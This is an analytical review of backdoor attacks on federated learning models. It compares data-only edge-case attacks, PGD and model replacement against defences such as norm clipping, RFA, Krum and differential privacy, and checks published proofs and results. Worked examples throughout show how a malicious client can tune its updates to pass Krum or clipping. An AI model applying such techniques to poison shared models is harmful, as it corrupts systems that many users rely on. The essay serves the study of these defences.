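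NP-hardness describes the worst case. No fast method works for every network, unless all problems whose solutions are easy to check are also easy to solve, but backdoors in trained image classifiers may still be easy to find. Software solves many large practical 3-SAT problems, and a federated attacker doesn't build the global model from a hard 3-SAT problem.

The proposition also counts every disagreement with g as a backdoor. The CIFAR-10 network had a test accuracy of 77.68% when Wang and colleagues' experiments began, so it already mislabelled more than a fifth of the test images. For a network like that, the answer to the NP-hard question is yes, but this does not show whether anyone attacked it. A useful detector would have to separate planted errors from ordinary ones without g, since anyone who had a perfect labelling function could use it in place of the network.

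*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (2022) uses cryptography to show that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with the complete network and its training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. The trainer follows the normal procedure on the given data and tampers only with the random choices made during training. The proof covers two kinds of model built from random features and assumes that the trainer controls the whole training run. The result does not carry over directly to federated learning, where a client controls only one update among many.

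### A hidden region that isn't small

Proposition 2 is meant to show why backdoors on rare inputs are especially hard to find. Wang and colleagues assume that inputs are spread uniformly over the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, so each of the n coordinates is an independent random number between 0 and 1. They define two networks with one unit each:

f(x) = max(mean(x) − 1, 0) and g(x) = max(mean(x) − 1/2, 0),

where mean(x) is the average of the coordinates. The first network outputs 0 on the entire cube. The second gives a positive output only where the mean is above 1/2. Everywhere else the two networks have the same output and the same gradient (both zero), so a search that sees only outputs and gradients finds no difference unless it starts inside the region where they differ.

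The probability of that region is exactly 1/2 for every n, not at most e^(−n/2) as the preprint states. Replacing every coordinate x_i by 1 − x_i leaves the uniform distribution unchanged and turns a mean above 1/2 into one below it, so both halves are equally likely. A defender who tried ten random inputs would have only about a one in a thousand chance of missing the region.

The proof misapplies Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent numbers between 0 and 1, the probability that their mean exceeds its expected value by at least t is at most e^(−2nt²). The preprint's figure comes from setting t = 1/2, as if the expected mean were 0. The expected mean is 1/2, so t is 0 and the inequality gives only the useless bound of 1.

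A higher threshold repairs the argument. If g(x) = max(mean(x) − 3/4, 0), the mean has to exceed its expected value by 1/4, and the probability is at most

e^(−2n/16) = e^(−n/8).

For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, this is about 10⁻¹⁶⁷. The two networks still differ at the corner where every coordinate is 1, but by 1/4 instead of the original 1/2. The preprint of Wang and colleagues' paper describes the region as "exponentially low", which the conference version changes to "vanishingly small". With a threshold of 1/2, even this weaker wording would be wrong, because the probability would be 1/2 and would not shrink as n grows.

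The repaired proposition still covers only searches that use just the model's outputs and their gradients. Suppose the server's model is the network that responds in the hidden region. The server has the weights, so it can compute the sum inside the unit before the ReLU sets negative values to zero. That sum is mean(x) − 3/4. Its gradient points towards the hidden region from any starting point in the cube, so a search that follows it would find the backdoor.

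One reviewer questioned the assumption that inputs are uniformly distributed. The assumption also fits poorly with the paper's definition of edge-case data, which requires each target input to have a low probability. Under a uniform distribution every point has the same density, so the hidden region is rare only because it is small.

Natural targets are also far more common than the repaired bound suggests. If one image in 1,000 showed the attacker's target, a random sample of 3,000 images would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. A defender who could collect and correctly label such a sample would probably see the model misclassify the target, but would still have to work out whether an attacker had planted the error or it was an ordinary mistake.

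## The 2020 tests: success and stealth under five defences

The theorem does not establish whether training can find a nearby backdoored model or whether the server would accept it. Wang and colleagues tested both in simulation with three attacks: the data-only attack, PGD without replacement and PGD with replacement.

### The set-up

Every run began from a global model that already worked fairly well. The appendix of Wang and colleagues lists these starting points:

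| Task | Network | Test accuracy at the start | Included in the defence tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG-9 | 77.68% | Yes |
| EMNIST digits | LeNet | 88% | Yes |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-11 | 69.02% | No |
| Sentiment140 tweets | LSTM | 75% | Yes |
| Reddit next-word prediction | LSTM | 18.86% | No |

VGG-9 and VGG-11 are image networks with 9 and 11 layers, and LeNet is a much smaller one. An LSTM is a network that processes text one word at a time. The evidence about defences comes from three of the five tasks.

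At least two of these models could still have improved considerably with more training. *FedGrad* (2023), which proposes a later defence and reruns the three attacks, reports main-task accuracies of about 98% on EMNIST and 84% on CIFAR-10 in runs of 1,000 rounds. Model replacement was therefore probably less exact than it would have been near convergence.

In the defence tests, one attacker took part every ten rounds for about 500 rounds, sending about 50 malicious updates. Only the attacker held target examples. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment three times.

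The influence of an attacker who participates once every ten rounds depends on how many clients the server selects per round. On CIFAR-10 it selects ten, so with equal weights the attacker has a tenth of the weight in a tenth of the rounds, or 1% on average. On EMNIST, with 30 clients per round, the average is 0.33%. The paper gives two different client counts for Reddit. The main text gives 100 per round, which would make the attacker's average 0.1%, but the appendix twice gives ten, which would make it 1%. Reddit was not part of the defence tests, but the attacker followed the same schedule when Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the rare sentences. In that experiment, the attacker may therefore have had ten times as much influence as the main text implies.

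### The outcomes

Wang and colleagues present their results as curves without a table of numbers, and one of the conference's reviewers complained that most of the figures were too small to read. These are the outcomes they describe in words for the photographs and the tweets:

| Defence | Data-only attack | PGD without replacement | PGD with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Succeeds, slowly | Succeeds | Succeeds |
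| RFA (geometric median) | Succeeds, slowly | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Krum | Fails | Succeeds | No test |
| Multi-Krum | Fails on photographs, succeeds on tweets | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Weak differential privacy | Enough noise stops it (CIFAR-10 only; probably this attack) | No result | No result |

The PGD attacks' success depended on radii that the researchers had tuned to each defence. The appendix shows curves for EMNIST but does not describe the results for each defence separately.

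### Clipping and the geometric median only slow the attack

The data-only attacker does nothing to keep its update short, so the server shrinks it to the clipping threshold, which is 2 on CIFAR-10. Each clipped update moves the global model by at most about 0.2, but 50 of them in roughly the same direction can move it by up to 10 if honest training undoes little of the movement in between. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compared the defences against the data-only attack and found that clipping and RFA delayed the backdoor but did not prevent it.

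RFA similarly limits the effect of a long update by giving distant models less weight. Suppose nine honest models are at a distance of 1 from the estimate and the attacker's is at a distance of 5. The attacker's model gets a fifth of the weight of an honest one but is five times as far away, so it shifts the estimate by about 0.11, as much as each honest model does. It would have shifted a plain average by 0.5. RFA removes the advantage of a long update but still gives the attacker as much influence as any other client. A tenth of the total influence, once every ten rounds, was apparently enough for the attack to work.

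This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who stopped a backdoor on EMNIST with a clipping threshold of 3 even though their attacker took part in every round. Wang and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 2 on the same dataset, with a tenth as many attacks, and still report success for a tuned PGD attack. The obvious difference is the target, since honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of Sun and colleagues' ordinary 7s, but none had Wang and colleagues' church-record 7s. The two studies also used different networks, so the comparison is suggestive but not controlled.

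The data-only attack succeeded against both defences, so projection was not necessary. At most, it made the backdoor appear sooner. Projection made a much larger difference against Krum.

### Why Krum rejects one attack and helps another

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that all honest updates have length 1 and all updates are at right angles to each other. With nine honest clients and one attacker, Krum scores each update against its seven nearest neighbours.

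If the malicious update has length 3, its squared distance to each honest update is 10 and its score is 70. Each honest update scores 14, so Krum rejects the malicious one. Krum usually rejects a data-only attacker's updates in the same way, because they are long. In a related test on CIFAR-10, Krum never selected the attacker's update, but it also never selected updates from ten honest clients who held some of the aircraft images.

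Later work has found the same weakness in attacks that are not designed to keep the malicious model close to the global model. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), Krum cut the success of a trigger-based backdoor about fifteenfold, and to zero in two of five runs, because the backdoor changed the malicious update enough for Krum to reject it consistently.

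If the attacker uses PGD to shorten the update to 0.5, it scores 8.75, compared with 13.25 for each honest update, so Krum selects it and discards the rest. The global model then moves the full 0.5 towards the backdoor, compared with 0.05 under plain averaging. The attacker gets the effect of model replacement without having to scale the update, know the scaling factor or wait for honest updates to cancel out. For this reason, Wang and colleagues did not test PGD with replacement against Krum, and describe Krum as strengthening the attack.

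In each of the next nine rounds, Krum likewise selects one honest client and applies its full update to the global model, without averaging it with others. Such an update could quickly erase a backdoor on common inputs. A backdoor on Southwest aircraft is more likely to survive because none of those clients has a picture of one.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had pointed out this problem in 2018. Near convergence, honest updates scatter in many directions around the global model, so the densest region lies close to the global model itself. An attacker can train a backdoored model that falls in that region and submit it from every client it controls. The distance between these copies is zero, which lowers their scores further. In an experiment with 1,000 clients in a single round, an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them was very likely to be selected. The experiment did not measure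 how well the backdoor worked afterwards.

Dao and colleagues, whose benchmark includes edge-case attacks, judge Krum more favourably, calling it reliable against repeated attacks. Wang and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 also failed against Krum with their first choice of radius and succeeded only after they shrank it, so the disagreement may reflect how carefully each attacker adapted to Krum.

### Multi-Krum rejects too little

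With ten clients and one tolerated attacker, Wang and colleagues' version of Multi-Krum discards only one update per round, the one that differs most from the others. A malicious update therefore gets through whenever an honest client's update differs even more.

In the example above, suppose one of the nine honest updates has length 4 instead of 1. Its score is then 119, compared with 70 for a malicious update of length 3. Krum still selects one of the short updates, but Multi-Krum discards the honest outlier and includes the malicious update in the average. This probably explains why the data-only attack on the tweets failed against Krum and succeeded against Multi-Krum. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker's update was short enough to pass Multi-Krum, the looser rule, but not Krum.

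A PGD attacker has to do more against Multi-Krum than against Krum, because the server averages the malicious update with the others it accepts. Scaling the update to offset this averaging is useful again, as long as the scaled update still scores well enough to be accepted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had suggested combining scaling with a constraint on the update, using a distance penalty instead of a projection.

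*FedGrad* gives numbers for the same three attacks under Multi-Krum:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: backdoor accuracy | CIFAR-10: main-task accuracy | EMNIST: backdoor accuracy | EMNIST: main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | 67.35% | 84.48% | 94.87% | 98.38% |
| PGD without replacement | 67.38% | 84.28% | 96.65% | 98.36% |
| PGD with replacement | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

These results differ from the 2020 ones in two ways. The data-only attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded about two-thirds of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it had trouble passing Multi-Krum. PGD without replacement did no better than the data-only attack. The runs in *FedGrad* were twice as long, which gives a slow attack more time, but other differences in the set-up could also explain the results.

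PGD with replacement achieved perfect backdoor accuracy by ruining the global model. Main-task accuracy was 10%, which is what a ten-class classifier gets by giving every input the same label. A model that labels every image a truck will also label Southwest aircraft as trucks. The attack passed the aggregation rule, but anyone who tests the model will notice the failure immediately. A smaller radius or scaling factor might have avoided the collapse.

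### Weak differential privacy

The evidence on the fifth defence is the most limited, and it is mixed. Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that their attacks are robust to defences based on differential privacy. But their plots comparing the three attacks cover only the other four defences, and in the one experiment they describe with added noise, they found that noise can stop the backdoor, though it also lowered ordinary accuracy.

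That experiment used CIFAR-10 with noise levels (standard deviations per parameter) between about 0.0005 and 0.003. Ten honest clients also had the aircraft images, with correct labels, so the backdoor had to survive their training as well as the noise, and the noise may account for only part of the result. The appendix is unclear about which noise levels belong to which task, because it lists 0.005 for "Task 1" and then 0.001 and 0.002, also for "Task 1".

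A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper was surprised that the privacy defence seemed ineffective. The reviewer had expected it to reduce main-task accuracy too, and the steady curves made them wonder whether it was calibrated correctly.

Noise at a level of 0.001 probably weakens the backdoor by disturbing the whole network, which would explain why ordinary accuracy fell as well. The CIFAR-10 network has more than four million parameters, so this noise adds a random change with a length of at least 2 to the global model every round. A clipped malicious update can move the model by at most 0.2, a tenth of that. But the noise is spread over millions of directions, and in the direction of the backdoor it typically amounts to only 0.001, far too little to cancel the malicious update.

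Other results with noise are hard to compare. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement, scaled to fit the clipping threshold, on a word predictor. They still measured 25% backdoor accuracy at a noise level of 0.1, over 30 times the highest level in Wang and colleagues' plot. But networks may differ in how much noise they tolerate, and the two experiments also differed in task, clipping threshold and number of malicious clients.

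### How often the attacker takes part

Wang and colleagues varied the attack frequency for the data-only attack on CIFAR-10. In one set of runs, a single attacker took part every round, or once every 10, 20 or 100 rounds. In the other, the attacker controlled a fixed 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the 200 clients and attacked whenever the server selected one of them.

The two sets overlap. A pool of 0.5% is a single client, which the server selects about once every 20 rounds. On average, a pool of 1% supplies one malicious update every 10 rounds, a pool of 2% one every 5, and a pool of 5% one every 2.

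Backdoor accuracy rose more slowly when attacks were less frequent. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even a very infrequent attacker gradually succeeds if training continues for long enough. Whether this holds depends on how much of the backdoor survives between attacks. Suppose each attack adds one unit of strength to the backdoor, and honest training preserves 99% of the strength each round. If the attacks continue indefinitely, the strength just after an attack approaches

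1/(1 − 0.99^T),

where T is the number of rounds from one attack to the next. The limit is 100 for an attack every round, 10.5 for one every ten rounds and 1.6 for one every 100 rounds. If the model needs a strength of 5 before it gives the attacker's label, the slowest attacker never succeeds, however long training lasts. If honest training removes nothing, the strength grows without limit at any frequency.

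The conclusion is therefore most plausible for targets that honest clients never correct, which are the targets used in this test. The conference version plots only one accuracy for each attack frequency, so it doesn't show whether the infrequent attacks were still gaining strength or had levelled off.

Wang and colleagues say that an edge-case backdoor requires an attacker to control 0.5% to 1% of clients, a range in which Sun and colleagues' backdoor was already losing strength. Even the lower figure is hard to reach outside a simulation, because in a system with ten million phones it means compromising 50,000 of them.

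### The size of the network

The experiments in which wider networks were easier to backdoor covered a large range of sizes. On CIFAR-10, doubling the width of the convolutional layers roughly quadruples the weights in most of them, because each has twice as many inputs and outputs.

For the tweets, narrowing the LSTM from a width of 200 to 25 also shortened the vector that represents each word. With a vocabulary of 135,071 words, these vectors alone shrank from about 27 million numbers in total to 3.4 million. Wang and colleagues report that the backdoor was easy to insert at widths of 100 and above and harder below that.

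Bagdasaryan and colleagues had suggested that spare capacity helps a backdoor, and Sun and colleagues had listed the effect of model size as an open question. The 2020 tests support the suggestion, but main-task accuracy also fell in the smaller network, which is a drawback of using one as a defence. Wang and colleagues mention no defence in these runs. The same training may produce a longer update in a larger network, which is harmless to the attacker under plain averaging but could cause Krum to reject the update.

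### The missing comparison with plain replacement

The three attacks don't include the original model replacement, which has no distance limit during training. Wang and colleagues, citing Sun and colleagues, describe PGD as stronger than the original, but their plots can't show how much stronger.

Sun and colleagues state that norm clipping can stop unrestricted replacement, but they ran that attack as a baseline without a defence. When they varied the clipping threshold, they used an attacker that had already trained within the limit. Neither study therefore compares plain replacement with PGD under the same threshold.

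*Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (2023), a paper on a later defence, tested plain replacement, PGD and PGD with edge-case data against the same set of defences. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped plain replacement, but RFA and weak differential privacy did not, because both still let part of the malicious update into the global model. PGD got past Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA. PGD with edge-case data was the hardest to stop. These results support the view that plain replacement is at a disadvantage against rules that compare distances, such as Krum and Multi-Krum, but much less so against RFA.

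Even Krum doesn't always reject a scaled update. Dao and colleagues found that it failed against single-shot attacks because the scaled malicious updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other. By Krum's formula, this requires many attackers in the same round. In the earlier example with ten clients, four identical malicious updates of length 3 score 40 each and the honest updates score 30, so Krum selects an honest one. With five, the malicious updates score 30 and the honest ones 38, so Krum selects a malicious one. An attacker with one client, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, has no other malicious updates close to its own.

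The tests also gave the PGD attacker information that a real one might lack. On CIFAR-10, the attack without replacement used a radius of 2, the same as the server's clipping threshold. Sun and colleagues suggest that a server could choose its threshold at random so that the attacker would not know it. A wrong guess can lose the attacker the whole round under Krum, but it matters little under clipping, because the server only shortens an update that is too long. The data-only attack succeeded against clipping without any guess.

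In their appendix, Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker with full control can always get past robust aggregation, for example by training the malicious model to resemble the honest ones. They are more careful in their introduction, where they say they do not claim that the attack is robust to every defence. The argument in the appendix assumes that the attacker can predict what the honest models will look like, and that a model close enough to them to pass can still carry the backdoor.

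## Rare data or projection: later tests of which one does the work

Wang and colleagues used rare targets in all their defence tests in 2020, so the effects of the targets and of projected gradient descent (PGD) can't be separated in the results. Separating them requires tests with common targets as well as rare ones, and with attacks that do and don't control training.

Lycklama and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested most of these combinations in a study first published in 2021 and revised in 2023. They wanted to explain why Sun and colleagues had found that limiting the update norm largely stops backdoors, while Wang and colleagues had found that it does not.

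### Common and rare targets under the same limit

The study calls a target prototypical if it belongs to a group of inputs that is common in the data, and a tail target if honest clients rarely hold such inputs. It takes its targets from the earlier papers:

| Task | Prototypical target | Tail target |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (3,383 clients, 30 per round) | 7s by 30 randomly chosen writers, labelled "1" (310 images) | 7s from Swedish church records, labelled "1" (660 images) |
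| CIFAR-10 photographs (100 clients, 40 per round) | Green cars, labelled "bird" (30 images) | Southwest aircraft, labelled "truck" (784 images) |

The attacks began from partly trained models with 88% accuracy on digits and 80% on CIFAR-10. Lycklama and colleagues tested a data-only attacker and three attackers who controlled training and adapted to the server's limit. One of the three used PGD, and the other two used the later methods Neurotoxin and Anticipate. All clients knew the limit, and honest ones shortened their updates to meet it.

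Some tests used a fixed limit. Others set the limit each round at 1.5 times the median update norm, and this limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10.

The study tests plain model replacement only without a limit, so it does not compare that method with PGD under the same limit. Its comparison of data-only attacks with attacks that control training shows how much that control adds.

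### One malicious update

Without a limit, a single client could use model replacement to plant a backdoor on either prototypical target in one round, with a scaling factor of 30 on digits and 100 on CIFAR-10. With a limit of 4 on digits and 5 on CIFAR-10, all three adapted attacks failed. The single-shot attack still failed with a rare target, and it also failed under the median-based limit.

The server's averaging helps explain this. In the CIFAR-10 set-up each update has a weight of one hundredth, so an update of length 5 moves the global model by at most 0.05. A rare target can stop honest training from removing a backdoor only if the attack has already implanted one. Either both networks lacked a working backdoor that close to the global model, or none of the three methods could find one.

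*BackFed*, the 2025 benchmark by Dao and colleagues, supports the result with a different kind of backdoor, a fixed pattern of pixels. Under plain averaging, a single-shot attack with scaling reached 99.4% backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwritten characters. Norm clipping cut those rates to 0% and 0.5%.

### A malicious update in every round

Lycklama and colleagues next put one attacker in every round, or 3.3% of the selected clients on digits and 2.5% on CIFAR-10. Without a limit, backdoor accuracy on the prototypical targets stayed above 95% on digits and 80% on CIFAR-10. A fixed limit of 1 on digits or 5 on CIFAR-10 prevented the backdoor and barely reduced main-task accuracy.

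Under the median-based limit, the results depended strongly on the target:

| Attack | Prototypical target | Tail target |
|---|---|---|
| With control over training | Below 10% throughout | Reaches 50% after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on CIFAR-10 |
| Data-only | Also ineffective | Within 50% of the accuracy of the attack above |

Changing the target turned a failed attack into a successful one, while giving up control over training reduced accuracy by no more than about half. Rare data therefore accounts for most of the attack's success against a limit on update length. This largely resolves the contradiction, because Sun and colleagues attacked ordinary 7s while Wang and colleagues attacked rare inputs.

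Attackers still lose substantial accuracy when they give up control of training. Lycklama and colleagues call the data-only attack "similarly effective", which is an overstatement if it may reach only half the accuracy of attacks that control training. The whole difference cannot be attributed to PGD, because several of their comparisons use Anticipate to represent the attacks that control training.

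The slow success on CIFAR-10 agrees with the 2020 tests. Each of the 500 malicious updates could move the global model by 0.02 to 0.03, or 10 to 14 in total if they all pointed the same way and honest training didn't undo any of the movement. The 50 or so updates in the 2020 tests could also move it by up to 10 in total.

An attacker with enough clients doesn't need a rare target. On digits, the prototypical backdoor's accuracy stayed near zero with up to two attackers among the 30 selected clients but passed 50% with eight. On CIFAR-10, it took 20 attackers out of 40 to pass 50%. Data-only attacks reached at least 60% of the accuracy of Anticipate in these tests, so control over training was not decisive either.

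These experiments cover only limits on length. In the 2020 tests, projection mattered much more against Krum.

### Is rarity the only difference between the targets?

The digit test compares common and rare inputs fairly cleanly, although the attacker has about twice as many images of the tail target. Lycklama and colleagues also measure the prototypical backdoor on the attacker's chosen images, but the tail backdoor on separate test images. This should favour the prototypical backdoor, which makes its failure more convincing.

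The CIFAR-10 test is harder to interpret because both targets are unusual varieties of common classes. Only 30 of the 50,000 training images show green cars, and Southwest aircraft are also unusual. The targets differ more clearly in their number of examples. The attacker has 784 aircraft images but at most 30 of green cars, three of which the researchers kept for testing. Some of the tail target's advantage on CIFAR-10 may come from having more examples.

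Another experiment avoids this problem by adding a pixel pattern to the same prototypical images. Backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on CIFAR-10. Lycklama and colleagues explain that the pattern moves common images into a new, rare group. This is good evidence that honest examples had held the attack back, but a fixed pattern is also easy for a network to recognise, which could account for part of the gain.

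An attacker who controls training may achieve a similar separation without a pattern, as in the sunglasses attack from *Beyond Corner Patches*. Rare data is therefore the easier way to make a backdoor durable, but not the only way.

### What memorisation explains

Lycklama and colleagues attribute the success against tail targets to memorisation. Large collections of images and text contain many small groups of unusual examples, such as cars photographed from odd angles. A model has to learn from these few examples to handle similar inputs later. When only the attacker holds examples from such a group, no honest client supplies the correct label, and the model learns the wrong one much as it would learn a correct one.

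On this account, the attack exploits learning itself rather than a weakness in the averaging rule. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a norm bound can't stop the attack without damaging the model's ability to learn from unusual but benign data.

They cite theoretical work on why models need to memorise rare examples, and add an experiment with images of random static. Under the median-based limit, the model learned the attacker's label for the static almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds. Attacks that used only poisoned data did about as well as those that controlled training. Control over training seems to matter less the further a target lies from the honest clients' data.

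The static doesn't prove that the model memorised individual images, though. If every image carried the same label, as in the other attacks, the model could have learned the simple rule that static means "truck". The tests of the aircraft backdoor use different photographs from the attacker's, so that backdoor must also involve more than memorisation. It may be more accurate to say the model learned a false rule about a small group that nobody else had data on.

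A more direct test would be to make memorisation harder and check whether the tail backdoor weakens. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, and added noise would probably help. They leave the question open because both can affect accuracy and fairness.

### After the attacker leaves

The same study measured how long each backdoor lasted by planting it with a single unrestricted update and then letting honest training continue. The prototypical backdoors almost disappeared within a few rounds, but the tail backdoor on digits lasted at least 200 rounds. Backdoors that assigned labels to random static also lasted many rounds. This fits the earlier finding that honest clients remove a backdoor mainly by training on similar inputs with correct labels.

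Later attacks try to make the backdoor last longer by choosing the malicious update differently. *Neurotoxin* avoids changing the weights that honest clients change most. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) introduced Anticipate, which simulates several rounds of honest training and chooses an update that should still work after them.

Across ten image and language tasks, *Neurotoxin* reports that its method can double the durability of existing backdoors. However, Dao and colleagues point out that the paper used the same data to train and test the backdoor, which makes an attack look better than it would on new inputs.

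Wen and colleagues tested Anticipate with an attacker who took part in randomly chosen rounds among the first 500. There were 50 such rounds on Reddit and 100 on the other tasks, and honest training continued until round 2,000. Their baseline trained the malicious model without looking ahead and scaled its update to the maximum permitted length. The table gives average backdoor accuracy after the last attack:

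| Task | Target | Baseline | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clients with different mixtures of images | Images with an added pattern | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, images split at random | Images with an added pattern | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Next word on Reddit | "Pasta from Astoria is", completed with "delicious" | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Positive tweets that name Yorgos Lanthimos | 26.9% | 29.9% |

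Anticipate added only three percentage points on the tweets, the only target taken from the 2020 edge-case sets. The baseline reached only 27%, so the backdoor had room to improve, and the target's rarity alone had not protected it from honest training. Honest clients rarely mention the director but hold many other positive tweets with similar wording, which may have been enough to weaken the backdoor.

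In a further test, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted longer than the baseline's but took effect slowly, and Neurotoxin did worse overall than Anticipate. The comparison may have put Neurotoxin at a disadvantage. Neurotoxin normally uses the honest clients' combined update from the previous round. A randomly selected attacker seldom has that update, so Wen and colleagues estimated the relevant weights from the attacker's own data.

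Their baseline is not PGD, so these results don't show whether Anticipate outlasts PGD. Lycklama and colleagues compared PGD, Neurotoxin and Anticipate directly, on prototypical targets and while the attack was still running. Under a suitable limit, all three failed, and the three attacks' backdoor accuracies differed by less than ten percentage points. When the limit was ten times looser, at 15 times the median norm, all three succeeded, with PGD doing best on digits and Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10. The more elaborate methods had no consistent advantage over PGD.

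Durability also depends on the server's learning rate. Dao and colleagues found that a high rate made a pattern-based backdoor appear faster but also disappear faster once the attack stopped, while a low rate slowed both. A long-lasting backdoor may therefore partly reflect a global model that changes slowly.

### Rare targets in the 2025 benchmarks

*BackFed* includes edge-case data but reports no results for PGD. In its main tests, the attacker controlled 10% of clients and, for 300 rounds, took part whenever the server selected one of them. Honest training then continued for another 300 rounds. The benchmark used CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters from 3,550 writers.

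The table compares edge-case data with a fixed pixel pattern. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the number of rounds for which it stayed above 50% afterwards:

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10, edge-case | CIFAR-10, pattern | FEMNIST, edge-case | FEMNIST, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 46.6%, 0 rounds | 58.2%, 263 rounds | 91.6%, 198 rounds | 65.2%, 48 rounds |
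| Norm clipping | 46.8%, 0 | 48.9%, 127 | 93.8%, 184 | 66.9%, 51 |
| RFA (geometric median) | 54.0%, 39 | 81.0%, 70 | 96.5%, 139 | 99.4%, 156 |
| Krum | 32.5%, 0 | 5.1%, 0 | 96.5%, 132 | 0.2%, 0 |

Norm clipping hardly affected the edge-case attacks in *BackFed*, as Lycklama and colleagues would predict. It also had little effect on the pixel-pattern attack, which supports their view that a pattern creates a rare group of its own. *BackFed* has no common, unmodified target for comparison, so it can't show how much rarity contributed.

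More surprisingly, the attack reached 96.5% backdoor accuracy against Krum on FEMNIST by poisoning only the training data, whereas Wang and colleagues had needed PGD to get past Krum on photographs. *BackFed* also used Multi-Krum to identify malicious updates. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum caught only 2.1% of those trained on edge-case data, compared with 26.3% of those trained on the pixel pattern. Training on unusual handwriting may produce an update much like that of an honest client with unusual handwriting, which would make projection unnecessary.

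This result doesn't fit Dao and colleagues' view that Krum is reliable against repeated attacks. They also write that Multi-Krum reduced the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 to below 20%, but the figure in their table is 35.4%.

Their claim that edge-case backdoors generally last longer than pattern-based ones also has mixed support. It holds under plain averaging on FEMNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the edge-case backdoor lasted longer under only two of the eight rules. Part of the problem is how lifespan is measured. Under plain averaging the CIFAR-10 backdoor never rose above 50.5%, so a small drop was enough to give it a lifespan of zero.

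*BackFed* also reports that two durability methods, Neurotoxin and Dai and Li's Chameleon, worked less well when the malicious clients held different data from one another. Dao and colleagues think the clients then change different parts of the network, including parts that honest training overwrites. An attacker who compromises real phones would have to give them all the same data to avoid this.

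The other 2025 benchmark, *SoK*, describes PGD as part of the edge-case attack but does not report its effect separately. Zhang and colleagues averaged each attack's success over many defences, two training procedures and two ways of distributing the data:

| Attack | Backdoor accuracy, MNIST | Backdoor accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on ordinary images | 26.6% | 9.1% |
| Edge-case data | 59.7% | 40.5% |
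| Pixel pattern | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Model replacement | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Neurotoxin | 52.2% | 25.5% |

The difference between ordinary images and edge-case data supports the same conclusion as the ETH study, although projection may have contributed to the difference. Model replacement noticeably lowered main-task accuracy, which averaged 69.9% on MNIST, compared with 84.5% for the edge-case attack. Zhang and colleagues think simple attacks did well because they need little tuning. However, an average over defences can hide large differences, and an attacker who knows the server's rule would tune the attack to it.

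When the share of malicious clients was raised from 10% to 48% in a separate test on MNIST, the edge-case attack gained much less than attacks with pixel patterns. This could be an advantage for an attacker if a few clients are enough to plant the backdoor, but 10% is already a large share.

### Time to train the malicious model

Servers often set a deadline for returning updates. Dao and colleagues argue that realistic attacks must meet it, and criticise an attack that keeps training until its backdoor reaches a chosen success rate. They do not measure how long attackers take.

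The settings in the ETH study give a rough idea of how much extra computation an attacker who controls training uses. On digits, these attackers took 250 steps per round, while an average honest client needed fewer than 20. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 60 and about 16. Projection adds little computation. Simulating future rounds takes more, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that even the faster versions of Anticipate are much slower than their baseline. A data-only attacker with rare examples can do the same amount of training as everyone else.

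### How many clients could an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers assume far too many malicious clients. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. For systems of this kind, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for at most 0.1% of clients to be malicious if the attacker only poisons data, and at most 0.01% if the attacker controls training.

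The lower figure reflects the cost of taking over a device. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break their protections, rent a network of hacked phones, or build one through a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid security software and keep up with changes to the training code. Someone with that much access could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

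By this standard, the tests are very favourable to the attacker:

| Source | Malicious share of updates during the attack |
|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, realistic limit with control over training | 0.01% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, realistic limit for poisoned data | 0.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, defence tests | 0.33% on digits, 1% on CIFAR-10 |
| Wen and colleagues, random rounds on CIFAR-10 | 2% |
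| Lycklama and colleagues, one attacker per round | 2.5% on CIFAR-10, 3.3% on digits |
| Dao and colleagues | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues, test of different shares | 10% to 48% |

A smaller share makes a repeated attack much slower. If updates have the same maximum length and honest training removes none of the backdoor, an attack that takes 500 rounds with a 1% share would take 5,000 with 0.1% and 50,000 with 0.01%. The last figure is five times the length of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction run, which lasted 10,000 rounds. If honest training removes even a little of the backdoor each round, the slower attacks may never succeed.

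These limits also affect the choice between rare data and projection. PGD requires control over training, so with the same effort an attacker might compromise ten times as many clients by poisoning only their data. In the ETH tests on tail targets, control over training at most roughly doubled backdoor accuracy. Against norm clipping, adding more clients with rare data would probably help the attacker more than using PGD. Against Krum on photographs, where the data-only attack failed in 2020, an attacker might still need PGD.

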